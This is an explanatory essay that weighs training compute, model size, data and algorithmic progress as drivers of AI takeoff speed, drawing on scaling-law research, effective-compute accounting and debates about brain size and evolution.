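# Compute and scale against algorithmic progress as drivers of AI takeoff speed

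## The claim and the quantities it compares

An AI takeoff is a period in which AI capability rises quickly because AI systems have taken over much of the work of improving AI. Developers today improve their systems in two broad ways. They spend more compute on training, which means larger neural networks, more data and more chips, and they look for better algorithms, which yield a more capable system from the same compute. Some people who study takeoff think its speed depends less on the size of AI systems and the compute behind them than on the discovery of better algorithms.

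This matters for policy as well as forecasting. Chips and data centres take time to build and governments can count them, whereas a better algorithm doesn't require a new factory. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, point out that most proposals for governing AI focus on hardware, for instance by requiring safety tests for any system trained with more than a set amount of computation. Fast software progress would make such thresholds out of date.

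### Three questions inside one claim

"Algorithms matter more than compute" can mean that better methods have contributed more than extra compute to the gains in AI capability so far. It can also mean that methods can change faster than the stock of chips during a takeoff, or that methods would keep improving even if compute stopped growing.

Compute can account for most past progress even if software contributes more to the speed of an AI takeoff. In an example with invented numbers, a developer quadruples its training compute every year for ten years, while its researchers find methods that halve the compute needed for any given result each year. Quadrupling is two doublings, and halving the need is equivalent to one more, so compute has supplied two thirds of the progress. Then AI systems take over the research. Chip production does not speed up, and compute still doubles twice a year,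 but the automated researchers raise the contribution from better methods to five doublings a year. Software now supplies five of the seven doublings.

Neither figure shows how much the gains from new methods depend on growth in compute. The methods may work equally well at every model size, in which case the developer could stop buying chips and keep its five doublings. Or they may pay off mainly because each year's models are larger than the last, in which case the five doublings would shrink to one without new chips. Both possibilities fit the same history, so even if compute drove the past decade, it won't necessarily set the pace of a takeoff, and chips could still matter even if software moves fastest.

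There is also a mismatch between the questions and the data. As Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* observes, people care most about the future, including a future in which total compute stays constant, while the data describe a past in which compute kept growing. (Forethought is a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI.)

### Size, compute and software

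A neural network is a long chain of arithmetic whose result depends on a large set of adjustable numbers, its parameters. A language model learns by reading text in the form of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and adjusting its parameters so as to predict the next token better. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that this takes. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, use the standard approximation:

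training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The factor of six is the approximate number of operations per parameter needed to train on one token. Processing the token takes roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter, and working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about twice as many operations, or four. Training a model with 10 billion parameters on 200 billion tokens therefore takes about 1.2 × 10²² operations.

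The original claim conflates model size, measured in parameters, with scale, measured in training compute, and the formula also separates these. The two usually rise together, but they don't have to. A developer can raise training compute tenfold by training a model of the same size on ten times as much text.

AI developers use compute for training, inference and experiments. Inference compute is what a trained model uses each time it runs. It takes roughly two operations per parameter for every token, so a model that reasons at length before answering uses many times more compute than one that replies at once. Experimental compute is what researchers use for test runs. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) treat these uses separately in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. In their model of AI progress, training compute raises capability directly, whereas experimental compute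 and the inference compute that runs automated researchers help to find better algorithms. A freeze on chips could therefore slow progress in two ways, by capping the final training run and by slowing the search for better algorithms. It need not cap the largest run immediately, because a developer with a fixed stock of chips can still move them from one use to another.

Memory is a separate constraint. Chips have to store the parameters and intermediate results and move them fast enough to keep the arithmetic units busy. Patel and Han list shortages of memory and bandwidth among the problems that arise as models and clusters grow. A technique that relieves such a shortage counts as software, even when its main effect is to let developers use more compute.

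Software progress means any gain in capability that does not come from more compute. Eth and Davidson's list of its sources includes network architecture, training procedure, data collection, prompting, fine-tuning (further training that shapes a model's behaviour) and "scaffolding", the surrounding programs that let a model use tools or work through a task in stages. Algorithmic progress is the narrower part that comes from better architectures, optimizers (the rules for adjusting parameters) and training procedures. Many writers use "algorithmic progress" to mean all software progress. Anson Ho of Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, says in *The Least Understood Driver of AI Progress* (2026) that he does this too, and calls the phrase "probably a bit of a misnomer" because so much of the gain may come from data. The claim about takeoff is loose in the same way, since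 better data could turn out to be the main driver, which would support a claim about software progress but hardly one about algorithms.

### What takeoff speed measures

Takeoff speed is how fast AI capability rises once AI systems do much of the AI research. An estimate of it needs a start point and an end point, and authors choose different ones. Tom Davidson's report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023), counts the years from AI that could readily automate 20 per cent of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to AI that could readily automate all of them. He also considers measuring the time economic growth takes to rise from 5 to 30 per cent a year, and notes that the book *Superintelligence* starts only at human-level AI and ends at superintelligence. Eth and Davidson's analysis starts when AI can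 do all of AI research and development.

The choice of starting point can bias the comparison. Measuring takeoff from the 20 per cent mark includes years in which people are still spending heavily on chips, so both hardware and software can improve. If the measurement instead starts at full automation of research, and hardware is assumed to stay constant, only software can improve.

Eth and Davidson define a software intelligence explosion as accelerating AI progress that comes from AI improving AI software while the stock of hardware stays roughly fixed. They hold hardware fixed to isolate the effect of software, but expect that new chips would keep arriving in practice. Software that became ten times more efficient every year would not meet their definition, because the yearly factor itself has to grow. Cunningham and colleagues use "self-sustaining acceleration" for a similar idea, in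 which AI systems are enough to speed up progress without growth in outside inputs such as human labour or training compute. They reserve "intelligence explosion" for the stricter case in which capabilities would reach infinity in a finite time. Two authors may therefore disagree about whether an explosion is likely only because they define it differently.

### Building effective compute

To set compute against software one needs a common unit, and the usual one is effective compute. Ho constructs it from a graph.

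The vertical axis shows capability, which has to be a single number. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, obtain such a number by assuming that a model's score on a test depends on the gap between the model's capability and the test's difficulty, along an S-shaped curve, and then fitting the capabilities and difficulties to results from many tests at once. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which Epoch AI updates as new models appear, applies the same method. The horizontal axis shows training compute on a logarithmic scale, so that each step to the right multiplies compute by ten. Suppose that capability rises along a straight line on this graph:

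capability = a + b × log₁₀(C)

Here C is training compute, a sets the height of the line, and b is the number of points that a tenfold increase in compute adds.

Now a researcher finds a better method, one that reaches every level of capability with a tenth of the compute. On a logarithmic axis a tenth is one step, so the whole line moves one step to the left and stays parallel to the old one. The size of the shift gives the compute-equivalent gain: how many times more compute the old method needs to match the new one. With g for the gain, which is 10 in this case, the new line is

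capability = a + b × log₁₀(g × C)

Effective compute is g × C, where C is physical training compute and g is the compute-equivalent gain over a fixed reference method. If g is 10, a run of 10²⁴ operations with the new method does as well as a run of 10²⁵ with the reference method, so its effective compute is 10²⁵ operations.

Because the two factors multiply, their logarithms add, so the invented developer above could count doublings of compute and doublings of software in one sum. Physical compute is itself the performance a dollar buys multiplied by the number of dollars spent. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, multiplies the growth rates of hardware performance, investment and algorithmic efficiency.

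Effective compute assumes that enough extra compute could have matched any algorithmic improvement. Davidson's framework explicitly assumes that some amount of compute would have sufficed to train human-level AI using the ideas of 2020. If an old method levels off below what a new one can reach, no amount of compute lets it catch up, and the gain has no finite value in effective compute. The measure can also overstate progress at the frontier. Ege Erdil and colleagues warn in *GATE* (2025), their economic model of AI automation, that software progress may reduce the compute needed for existing capabilities faster than it extends the frontier, and that effective compute combines the two. Ho gives the example of distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one. It greatly reduces the compute needed to reach a known level of capability, but it doesn't let a developer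 whose largest run is 10²⁵ operations get more out of another run of that size.

This matters for takeoff because a fall in the price of last year's capability could look like rapid software progress on the graph without making the best systems better. It might still speed up research, since labs could run more copies of a cheaper model.

### When the new line is steeper

So far the new line has run parallel to the old one, so the gain has been the same at every scale, but it can also vary with scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) therefore defines the compute-equivalent gain as a function f(C), where the new method with C / f(C) operations matches the old method with C. An improvement is scale-independent if f is constant and scale-dependent if f changes with compute. The cases that matter most for takeoff are those in which f grows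 with compute.

Suppose the old and new lines cross at 10¹⁸ operations, so that the two methods perform equally well there, and the new line is a quarter steeper. To match a new-method run of C operations, the old method has to travel 1.25 times as far along the logarithmic axis from the crossing point. The gain at that level of capability is then

gain = (C / 10¹⁸)^0.25

The table sets this beside the parallel line with its constant gain of 10. The figures are made up to show the mechanism.

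| Operations in the new-method run | Gain, parallel line | Gain, steeper line |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁸ | 10 | 1 |
| 10²² | 10 | 10 |
| 10²⁴ | 10 | about 32 |
| 10²⁶ | 10 | 100 |

*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) expresses the same idea using the scaling law, the fitted formula that predicts a model's error from its parameters, data and compute. A scale-dependent improvement raises the exponent in this formula, so error falls faster as compute grows.

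A steeper line makes it harder to separate software progress from growth in compute. A developer who adopts the new method at 10²² operations and then scales up to 10²⁶ multiplies physical compute by 10,000. The gain over the old method rises from 10 to 100, so effective compute grows 100,000-fold. An observer who divides out the growth in physical compute will record a further tenfold of software progress, although nobody invented anything during the scale-up.

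Past share therefore has no single value. Moving from the old method at 10²² operations to the new method at 10²⁶ raises effective compute by six factors of ten. If the developer changes method first and then scales up, the change of method supplies one factor of ten and scaling supplies five. If the developer scales up first, the change of method supplies two and scaling supplies four. The start and finish are the same in both cases, and how to credit the one factor of ten that comes from method and scale reinforcing each other is a matter of convention.

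The choice of reference method matters as much. The developer's gain keeps rising as its runs get larger if it is measured against the old method, but stays at 1 if it is measured against the new one. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that measurements from a fixed starting point can continue to show rapid algorithmic progress even when current models gain nothing from it.

If the developer's runs are held at 10²² operations, the gain from the scale-dependent method stays at 10 until someone finds another method. Finding one may also be harder, because in the small tests a limited budget allows, a scale-dependent method can look unremarkable or even worse than the one it would replace. Researchers could still make progress at constant compute by finding methods that help at every scale, or steep ones whose advantage is already large at the scale they have. One of the main disagreements between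 the camps is how much past progress came from steep methods and how much future progress would.

### The main camps

Eth and Davidson make the clearest case that AI software progress can accelerate on fixed hardware. They argue that AI able to do all AI research would supply far more researchers than the field has now, and that each improvement could strengthen the next round of research enough to overcome diminishing returns. They accept that fixed compute limits experiments and that training runs take months, but expect more efficient methods to ease both constraints.

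Gundlach and colleagues argue that software gains depend on compute growth, so that limits on energy, chip supply or permitted compute would also slow algorithmic progress if most efficiency gains are scale-dependent. Ho leans toward this view but doesn't think the bottlenecks are strong enough to rule out a software intelligence explosion. Forethought accepts much of the premise in its notes but is less sure what follows from it, because larger compute budgets may allow researchers to find methods that nobody could have found before, and an explosion that began with far more chips might go further than the past suggests.

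The remaining camp thinks that people who debate compute against algorithms overlook data. Beren Millidge, in *Most algorithmic progress is data progress* (2025), argues that forecasters use "algorithmic progress" for whatever is left after they subtract compute, and that most of this remainder is better training data. Patel and Han also favour data as the explanation for progress in the first and broadest stage of training, but they suspect that new model designs helped mainly by making larger amounts of compute usable. On this view, a shortage of good data could slow a takeoff even with plenty of chips and ideas. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) accepts that data would slow progress but denies that it would stop progress from accelerating.

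## What brains and evolution suggest about size

People were arguing about takeoff before they could compare large training runs. Their only working example of general intelligence was the human brain, so those who disagreed about compute and algorithms argued from its size and evolution.

### Why hominid brains grew

Human brains are about four times as large as chimpanzee brains. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a theorist at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), says that most of the difference in ability between the two species is almost certainly algorithmic, meaning that it comes from how the brain processes information rather than from its size. He argues that natural selection can change the size of an organ quickly, so if a fourfold enlargement had been enough to turn the brain of *Australopithecus*, an early hominid, into a human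 one, evolution would probably have needed much less than five million years.

Yudkowsky's main argument starts from the limited energy an animal has to divide among its organs. If an extra unit of energy did more for survival and reproduction in the immune system than in the brain, selection would favour animals that used less energy on the brain, until the two returns were about equal. The human brain uses about 20 per cent of the body's energy. Suppose a mutation lets it do the same work on 19 per cent. If extra neurons added little thinking, or extra thinking brought little benefit, the brain would shrink and the saved energy would go elsewhere. Hominid brains grew instead, so Yudkowsky infers that better algorithms raised the return on size enough to make a larger brain worth the energy it used. Economists call this pattern the Jevons paradox. For example, when lamps become more efficient,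 people may spend more on lighting in total, because each unit of spending buys more light.

This would be a scale-dependent improvement, shown by a steeper line on the graph of capability against compute. The argument is therefore better evidence that wiring and size reinforce each other than that wiring matters more. Yudkowsky accepts that the brain's growth is very weak evidence of how much extra size would help with the wiring held constant. He concludes only that human intelligence did not require a hundredfold larger brain, which counts against models where every step in intelligence takes exponentially more hardware. He expects algorithms to dominate a takeoff but allows that hardware alone might start one, much as adding more of the same uranium bricks can make a nuclear pile go critical.

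Even the inference about wiring is open to doubt, because brains could have grown for other reasons. A richer diet would have made it easier to supply neurons with energy. Once hominids could teach each other techniques, a larger brain would have been more useful because there was more to learn, even if its design hadn't changed. The factor of four is also hard to interpret. Difficult childbirth may have limited head size and kept much larger brains from evolving, in which case the evolutionary record can't show what such brains could do. However, Yudkowsky notes that Neanderthals may have had larger brains than modern humans.

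The fossil record also doesn't give a speed that applies to AI. Random mutation and selection took five million years, working one generation at a time. Researchers can change a design on purpose and copy the result the same day, but they may also run out of easy changes that evolution never needed.

### A scaled-up primate brain

*The remarkable, yet not extraordinary, human brain as a scaled-up primate brain* (Herculano-Houzel, 2012) reports that the human brain has about 86 billion neurons and roughly as many other cells, as expected of a primate brain enlarged to human size. The neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel made these counts with a quick method she developed for counting the cells in a whole brain. They contradict the older view that the human brain is exceptional, which people had used to explain human abilities because elephants and whales have larger brains (Herculano-Houzel,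 2009, *The Human Brain in Numbers*). MIRI's interview with her, *Suzana Herculano-Houzel on cognitive ability and brain size* (2014), attributes the human brain's distinction to its absolute number of neurons.

This seems to favour size over wiring, and Jake Cannell, an engineer who has written at length on brains and AI, uses it to make that case in *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2* (Cannell, 2023). He argues that human intelligence came from somewhat enlarging the standard primate brain and training it for longer, not from any new feature. He expects the capability of both brains and neural networks to follow the total compute they use for learning, which for a brain is its operations per second multiplied by the seconds it spends growing up. He puts the brain at about 10¹⁴ operations per second at its synapses, the connections between neurons, and thinks a graphics chip might need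 10¹⁶ to do equivalent work. At the higher rate, a billion seconds, or 32 years, comes to 10²⁵ operations. He estimated that training GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, took about the same number.

Cannell estimates that matching the brain takes 10²⁴ to 10²⁶ operations, depending partly on how well the software suits the chips. That factor of 100 could conceal years of algorithmic progress. The rule also assumes a good design. Cannell grants that the algorithm determines whether 10²⁵ operations produce an intelligent system, a weather simulation or noise. Developers who spend more on compute usually also adopt newer methods, so a ranking of successful systems by compute would look much the same whether compute alone mattered or both did.

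Neuron counts don't settle whether size or design matters more either, since they don't measure how neurons connect or how those connections change with learning. They do give slight support to design. Rodent neurons tend to get larger as brains grow from one species to the next, so the brain gains mass faster than it gains neurons. Primate neurons stay about the same size, so primates gain more neurons with each extra gram of brain. An early change in how brains are built meant that later growth added more neurons. This resembles Yudkowsky's account, except that the change happened long before humans.

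Whales are harder for the compute view to explain, because the long-finned pilot whale has about twice as many neurons in its cerebral cortex as a person does. Cannell responds that the whale matures sooner and that the open ocean offers fewer chances to learn, especially to learn tool use. That may be right, but it makes the quality of experience, or data in AI terms, a cause of intelligence separate from compute.

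Cannell also gives much of the credit to culture. He thinks people without it would not be much smarter than apes, and that the invention of language was a transition that can happen only once. Yudkowsky had raised the same problem ten years earlier, arguing that the more of the Moon landing one credits to writing and large populations, the less one can credit to better brains. But Yudkowsky doubts that a species as young as ours has already gained most of what it can from sharing knowledge, since AI systems might copy entire skills from one to another. If culture explains most of the gap between chimpanzees and people, that gap is a poor measure of how much either brain size or wiring adds to intelligence.

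The two men also disagree more about timing than about whether better algorithms exist. Cannell thinks a sudden improvement of many orders of magnitude is unlikely, because evolution explored the possibilities for hundreds of millions of years and reached similar solutions in distant lineages. But he says he has himself found room for perhaps a few orders of magnitude of improvement in software. He is arguing against a takeoff that lasts hours or days. His argument doesn't rule out a hundredfold gain spread over a year, which would still be a fast takeoff by most definitions.

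### Content against architecture

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, instead emphasized what a mind knows. He and Yudkowsky argued about takeoff in blog posts in 2008, which MIRI later collected in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). Hanson defended Cyc, a project to write common-sense knowledge into a database by hand. Its founder, Douglas Lenat, had previously built Eurisko, an early self-improving program, and had concluded that AI systems learned slowly mainly because they knew so little. Hanson found this plausible. If architecture is overrated, he reasoned, a developer with a brilliant new design gains only a modest lead, because the system still needs a large stock of content that many people have to build up over time.

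In a later post, Hanson compared minds to cities. New York works because many details fit together, and nobody expects a flash of insight to let a planner suddenly build a far better city. Hanson thought minds would improve gradually for the same reason.

Yudkowsky replied that knowledge is useless without circuitry that can handle it. Chimpanzees share about 95 per cent of human DNA and much of the brain's large-scale structure, but nobody can explain to a chimpanzee that Paris is the capital of France. He thought Cyc was even further from understanding that sentence. He argued that people underrate the brain's algorithms because they can't observe them working in their own heads.

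The success of language models has since counted against both sides. Hanson had called it "pure fantasy" that raw data and the right mathematical architecture would be enough for human-level intelligence. Yudkowsky had mocked the plan of buying a supercomputer as powerful as the brain and running the best neural networks on it, which he saw as a way to avoid understanding intelligence. Developers then got remarkable results by training general-purpose networks with huge amounts of text and compute. In a comment on *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a later assessment of the debate, a reader argues that Hanson's view implied deep learning could not work, since he expected each skill to need its own engineering.

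Hanson can still point out that the text is accumulated human content, and that models would have very little knowledge without it. But developers did not have to enter it by hand, and they could use so much of it partly because of architectures such as the transformer, a network design whose advantage over older ones grows with scale. Hanson has kept his view of the brain. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he reads the research on human uniqueness as showing that language and culture came from several modest improvements, with no clear change of architecture. For takeoff, his argument now raises the possibility that a better learning algorithm will need new content once a model has learned what people have written. Neither side of the debate estimates how quickly AI systems could produce that content.

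### Differences between people

People with brains of similar size vary a great deal in what they achieve. Yudkowsky's example is the mathematician John von Neumann, who was far more than twice as productive a scientist as the average person of his time but did not seem to need a brain twice as large. Brain size correlates with measured IQ at around 0.3, so it statistically accounts for about 9 per cent of the variation in IQ, and childhood nutrition or disease could explain part of that. If small differences in design or upbringing matter so much among people, similar changes might greatly improve an AI system without extra compute.

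A reader put this argument to Cannell, asking why software could not go further in whatever direction separates Einstein from the average person. Cannell replied that science is often a winner-take-all race, so for every Einstein there are many less famous scientists, and judging them by fame severely underestimates their ability. He also sees signs of a ceiling on ability. About 100 billion people have lived, and he thinks that without a nearby limit, at least a few of them should have been ten times as capable as von Neumann. Some of the remaining difference may come from starting early and concentrating for years, which is closer to better training than to a better algorithm.

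The cause of the inherited part also matters. Cannell suggested that harmful mutations hold most people back. If so, the most able people would be those with the fewest harmful mutations, and their ability would not show that a better design exists. Another commenter objected that genetic studies trace most of the variation in IQ to many common variants with small effects, as with height. In that case, intelligence well above the human range could be possible, since no one has all the favourable variants.

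Human minds of about the same size can differ substantially in ability, which a strict reading of the compute view would not predict. But we can't infer how much they differ from scientific output, because when a problem is just beyond most people's reach, a small difference in ability decides who solves it. The spread of ability in a population at one moment is also no guide to how long researchers would take to find the next improvement.

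### Learning from less data

People seem far ahead of language models in sample efficiency, which is how little data a learner needs to reach a given level of ability. The usual comparison is by word count. Cannell's rough estimates of the language a person takes in range from one billion tokens to six billion by the age of 30, and the higher figure includes inner speech. Chinchilla, a language model that DeepMind trained in 2022, learned from more than a trillion tokens, a few hundred to a thousand or so times as many. Developers have since widened the gap by training on much more text. If the brain can learn from so much less, a better learning algorithm must be possible.

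Counting all sensory input reverses the result. If the eyes send the brain about 10⁷ bits per second, a person receives 10¹⁶ bits in a billion seconds, a thousand times more than a model receives from a trillion tokens at ten bits each. This probably overstates the relevant data, because people born blind learn to speak and reason without visual input. The size of the gap depends on which data one considers relevant, and no one has a principled way to decide.

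The brain may also learn more from each word by using more compute on it. If it performs 10²⁵ operations, Cannell's central figure, over six billion tokens, it uses more than 10¹⁵ operations per token. Chinchilla has 70 billion parameters, and training it took about six operations per parameter for each token, or about 4 × 10¹¹ operations per token. The brain's figure is about 4,000 times higher. Most of the brain does other things, but even if only a tenth of its compute goes to language, the ratio is still about 400. Some of what looks like a better algorithm could be a different division of compute between the size of the learner and the amount of data.

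Games provide a cleaner test because one can count how many each player has played. Yudkowsky has cited AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that surpassed all human knowledge of Go after about a day of playing against itself, as a sign that software can be much better than the brain. Cannell points out that AlphaZero used 5,000 specialised chips and played far more games in that time than any expert plays in a lifetime, so it was no more data-efficient than a person. He adds that Go is too simple to make use of most of a large brain. One commenter doubted that Go's simplicity explains the result, because AI systems have also beaten people at Dota 2, a much more complicated video game.

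Evolution complicates all of these comparisons because it has already shaped a newborn's brain, while a language model starts with random parameters. In the 2008 debate, Hanson observed that babies inherit a great deal of information about which patterns to expect and attend to. Yudkowsky agreed that natural selection had supplied this information to people, and expected an AI's programmers to supply part of it and the AI to learn the rest. It might be fairer to compare a baby with a model that has finished its main training. Such models can often learn a new task from a few examples.

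But evolution can't have passed on very much information. The human genome has about three billion letters at two bits each, or roughly 750 megabytes. Cannell estimates the brain's capacity at about 10 terabytes, more than 10,000 times as much. The genome is too small to hold everything an educated person knows, though it could hold a layout, some learning rules and a set of useful expectations. An AI developer who found an equally good starting point could write it in a modest amount of code, and it would count as algorithmic progress.

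People's sample efficiency is reasonable evidence that better learning methods exist, at least for learning from limited text, but much weaker evidence that human or AI researchers will find them soon. The starting point for human learning evolved through trial and error in living animals over hundreds of millions of years, and nobody knows how to convert that process into years of research or the compute AI developers would need for experiments.

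## What parameters, data, compute and memory each buy

Developers of language models can test the effect of parameters, data or compute by training many networks of one design, changing one input at a time and recording the loss. Loss measures how badly a model predicts text. It is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next, averaged over many tokens. A loss of 2.13 means the model typically gave the right token a probability of about 12 per cent.

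### Kaplan and Chinchilla

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained transformers ranging from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion on 22 million to 23 billion tokens. Loss followed a power law in parameters, in data and in compute, as long as the other inputs were plentiful. Doubling the parameters, for example, reduced the loss by about 5 per cent. With the number of parameters fixed, varying the ratio of width to depth fortyfold changed the loss by only a few per cent. This suggests that scale matters more than shape among transformers. It doesn't rule out a better architecture, because the comparison was only between transformers.

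Kaplan and colleagues also found that the best model size grows as compute to the power 0.73 and the best amount of data as compute to the power 0.27, so a developer with ten times the compute should train a model more than five times as large on less than twice as much text. Developers roughly followed this rule. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion, but both learned from about 300 billion tokens.

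Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 models with up to 16 billion parameters for *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), and found instead that model size and data should grow in equal proportion. They attributed part of the disagreement to the learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the parameters and which developers lower gradually over a run. Kaplan and colleagues had used the same schedule for runs of every length. A model stopped halfway through a long schedule does worse than one trained on a schedule that ends at that point, so their short runs looked worse than they should have. Later researchers attributed the disagreement to other details. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) cites a study that removed the discrepancy by correcting for the computation in the last layer, the length of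 the warm-up period and the tuning of the optimizer at each scale. The 2025 paper also found that the rule of equal growth holds under a range of changes to the analysis.

Hoffmann and colleagues tested their rule by training Chinchilla with the same compute as Gopher but a quarter of the parameters and more than four times the data. Chinchilla scored 67.6 per cent on MMLU, an exam covering 57 subjects, against Gopher's 60.0. Chinchilla also had a better optimizer, so the split between parameters and data may not explain all of the difference, and this was the only such comparison at that scale. Still, the smaller model did better at equal compute, which is evidence against treating parameter count as the main driver of performance. The improvement counts as software progress because it came from knowing how to divide compute between parameters and data.

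### Ten times the compute, spent three ways

Hoffmann and colleagues summarised their results in a formula, with N for parameters and D for training tokens:

loss = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

E is a floor that reflects how unpredictable text is even to a perfect model. The other terms are the penalties for having a finite network and finite data. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, checked the published constants by reconstructing 240 of the training runs from the colours of the dots in a chart. The constants fitted badly. They implied about 70 tokens per parameter, although Chinchilla itself had used 20, and they came with error margins so narrow that over 600,000 training runs would have been necessary to justify them. The original team confirmed that its fitting program had stopped too early. The corrected formula agrees with the 20 to 1 ratio:

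loss = 1.8172 + 482.01 / N^0.3478 + 2085.43 / D^0.3658

The table starts from the first section's model, with 10 billion parameters and 200 billion tokens, because it has the same ratio of tokens to parameters. Each change in the table multiplies the model's training compute by ten, from 1.2 × 10²² to 1.2 × 10²³ operations.

| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Size penalty | Data penalty | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
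| Starting point | 10 billion | 200 billion | 0.160 | 0.153 | 2.131 |
| Ten times the parameters | 100 billion | 200 billion | 0.072 | 0.153 | 2.042 |
| Ten times the data | 10 billion | 2 trillion | 0.160 | 0.066 | 2.044 |
| Compute split equally | 32 billion | 630 billion | 0.107 | 0.101 | 2.025 |

Splitting the compute between parameters and data lowers the loss by 0.106, about a fifth more than spending it all on either one. The gap widens if the developer keeps adding only parameters. A second tenfold increase, to a trillion parameters, lowers the loss by only another 0.040, because the limited data still adds 0.153, which is now most of the loss that further scaling could remove. Even an infinitely large network could not get below 1.970 on 200 billion tokens, while a network with 100 billion parameters reaches 1.955 on 2 trillion tokens.

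Growing parameters and data together also brings diminishing returns, though they diminish more slowly. Each tenfold increase in compute removes about a third of the remaining distance to the loss floor, so halving that distance takes roughly fifty times the compute.

These are predictions of loss, and it isn't obvious how much a drop of 0.1 improves a model's abilities. *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal* (Sardana, Portes et al., 2024) compared the loss of 47 models with their average score on a large set of tests. The two were closely related, and as loss got lower, smaller reductions brought larger improvements in the score. So diminishing returns in loss need not mean diminishing returns in ability. Genewein and colleagues note that scaling laws have predicted capabilities well over a limited range, but that simple versions sometimes fail.

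The formula's more basic weakness is that it treats the penalties for size and data as independent and adds them. *Skaling* (2026) lets them interact. On one collection of training runs, its error in predicting larger models was about a third of the Chinchilla formula's, but the two errors were nearly the same for the most distant predictions. The Chinchilla constants also come from the text and training methods DeepMind used in 2022, so the table shows the general pattern but doesn't predict the loss of any current model.

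### Why developers train past the optimum

A ratio of 20 tokens per parameter gives the lowest loss for a fixed amount of training compute. That calculation does not include the compute needed to run the model after training, which is lower per token for a smaller model.

By the same formula, a network with 5 billion parameters can match the starting model's loss if it trains on about 500 billion tokens. That takes 1.5 × 10²² operations, 25 per cent more than the starting model's 1.2 × 10²². But the smaller network needs 10 billion operations for each token it reads or writes, half as many as the starting model. After about 300 billion tokens, the operations saved equal the extra operations used in training. A service handling a billion tokens a day would reach that point in ten months.

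Sardana and colleagues made this calculation for many combinations of quality and demand. They found that a developer who wants the quality of a 30-billion-parameter Chinchilla-style model, and expects 10 trillion tokens of use, could cut total compute by 28 per cent by training a 13.6-billion-parameter model on 2.84 times as much data. They also looked for a point at which a small network stops learning, but their smallest model, with 150 million parameters, was still improving at 10,000 tokens per parameter, though more slowly than expected. A formula fitted only to runs with ordinary ratios of tokens to parameters overestimates the benefit of extra data at extreme ratios.

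Meta trained the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens, or about 1,875 per parameter, according to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026). Taken at face value, the corrected formula implies that a network of about 33 billion parameters would have reached the same loss with less than a fifth of the training compute, but would have needed four times as much compute to run. Among models with downloadable weights, the ratio of training data to parameters in use has grown by a factor of 3.1 a year since 2022, and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts recent ones at 20 times the Chinchilla ratio.

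The leading commercial models also got smaller for a while. Epoch AI's *Frontier language models have become much smaller* estimates that OpenAI's GPT-4o had about 200 billion parameters and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet about 400 billion, probably an order of magnitude fewer than GPT-4. The companies don't publish these figures, and Epoch AI did not expect the shrinking to continue. If the estimates are roughly right, developers produced better models for a year or more without making them bigger. That supports the claim about takeoff that size matters less than people assume, if "size" means parameter count. The support is weaker if "size" means training compute, because training a small model on a very large amount of text still takes a great deal of compute.

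Training on more data also uses up the available text. The scaling formula treats every token as new, but a developer who runs out of new text has to repeat some. Each repetition helps less, and eventually the model starts to memorise its data. Larger models start memorising sooner.

### Longer answers and repeated attempts

A developer can also leave the model alone and spend more compute each time it runs. The simplest way is to let it try a problem several times. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

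pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If each attempt at a problem has a 5 per cent chance of success, ten attempts give a 40 per cent chance of at least one success and a hundred give 99 per cent. Scores on a whole test rise much more gradually, because the problems vary in difficulty. Suppose equal numbers of problems have success rates between 1 in 10 and 1 in 100, between 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000, and so on. A model with k attempts will solve most of the problems whose success rate is above 1 in k. Going from 10 attempts to 100 therefore adds about as many solved problems as going from 100 to 1,000, so the score rises in a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of the number of attempts.

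Pass@k counts a problem as solved if any of k attempts is correct, so it measures useful ability only where the correct attempt can be identified. Tests can check a computer program, and software can check a formal proof. For a research plan or a diagnosis, a hundred attempts that include one good answer may be little better than a single attempt.

Longer reasoning works differently, but the returns look similar. A model that writes out intermediate steps can use them as input, so each new token gives it another pass through the network with more to work from, and it can detect a mistake and start again. When OpenAI introduced o1, its first reasoning model, it published a chart of scores on AIME, an American mathematics competition. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) estimates from the chart that scores rose from about 20 to 80 per cent with a hundredfold increase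 in inference compute. That is about 30 percentage points for each factor of ten, so the second 30 points took ten times as much compute as the first. This pattern would be expected if problems differ in how much reasoning they need in the same way as they differ in success rate.

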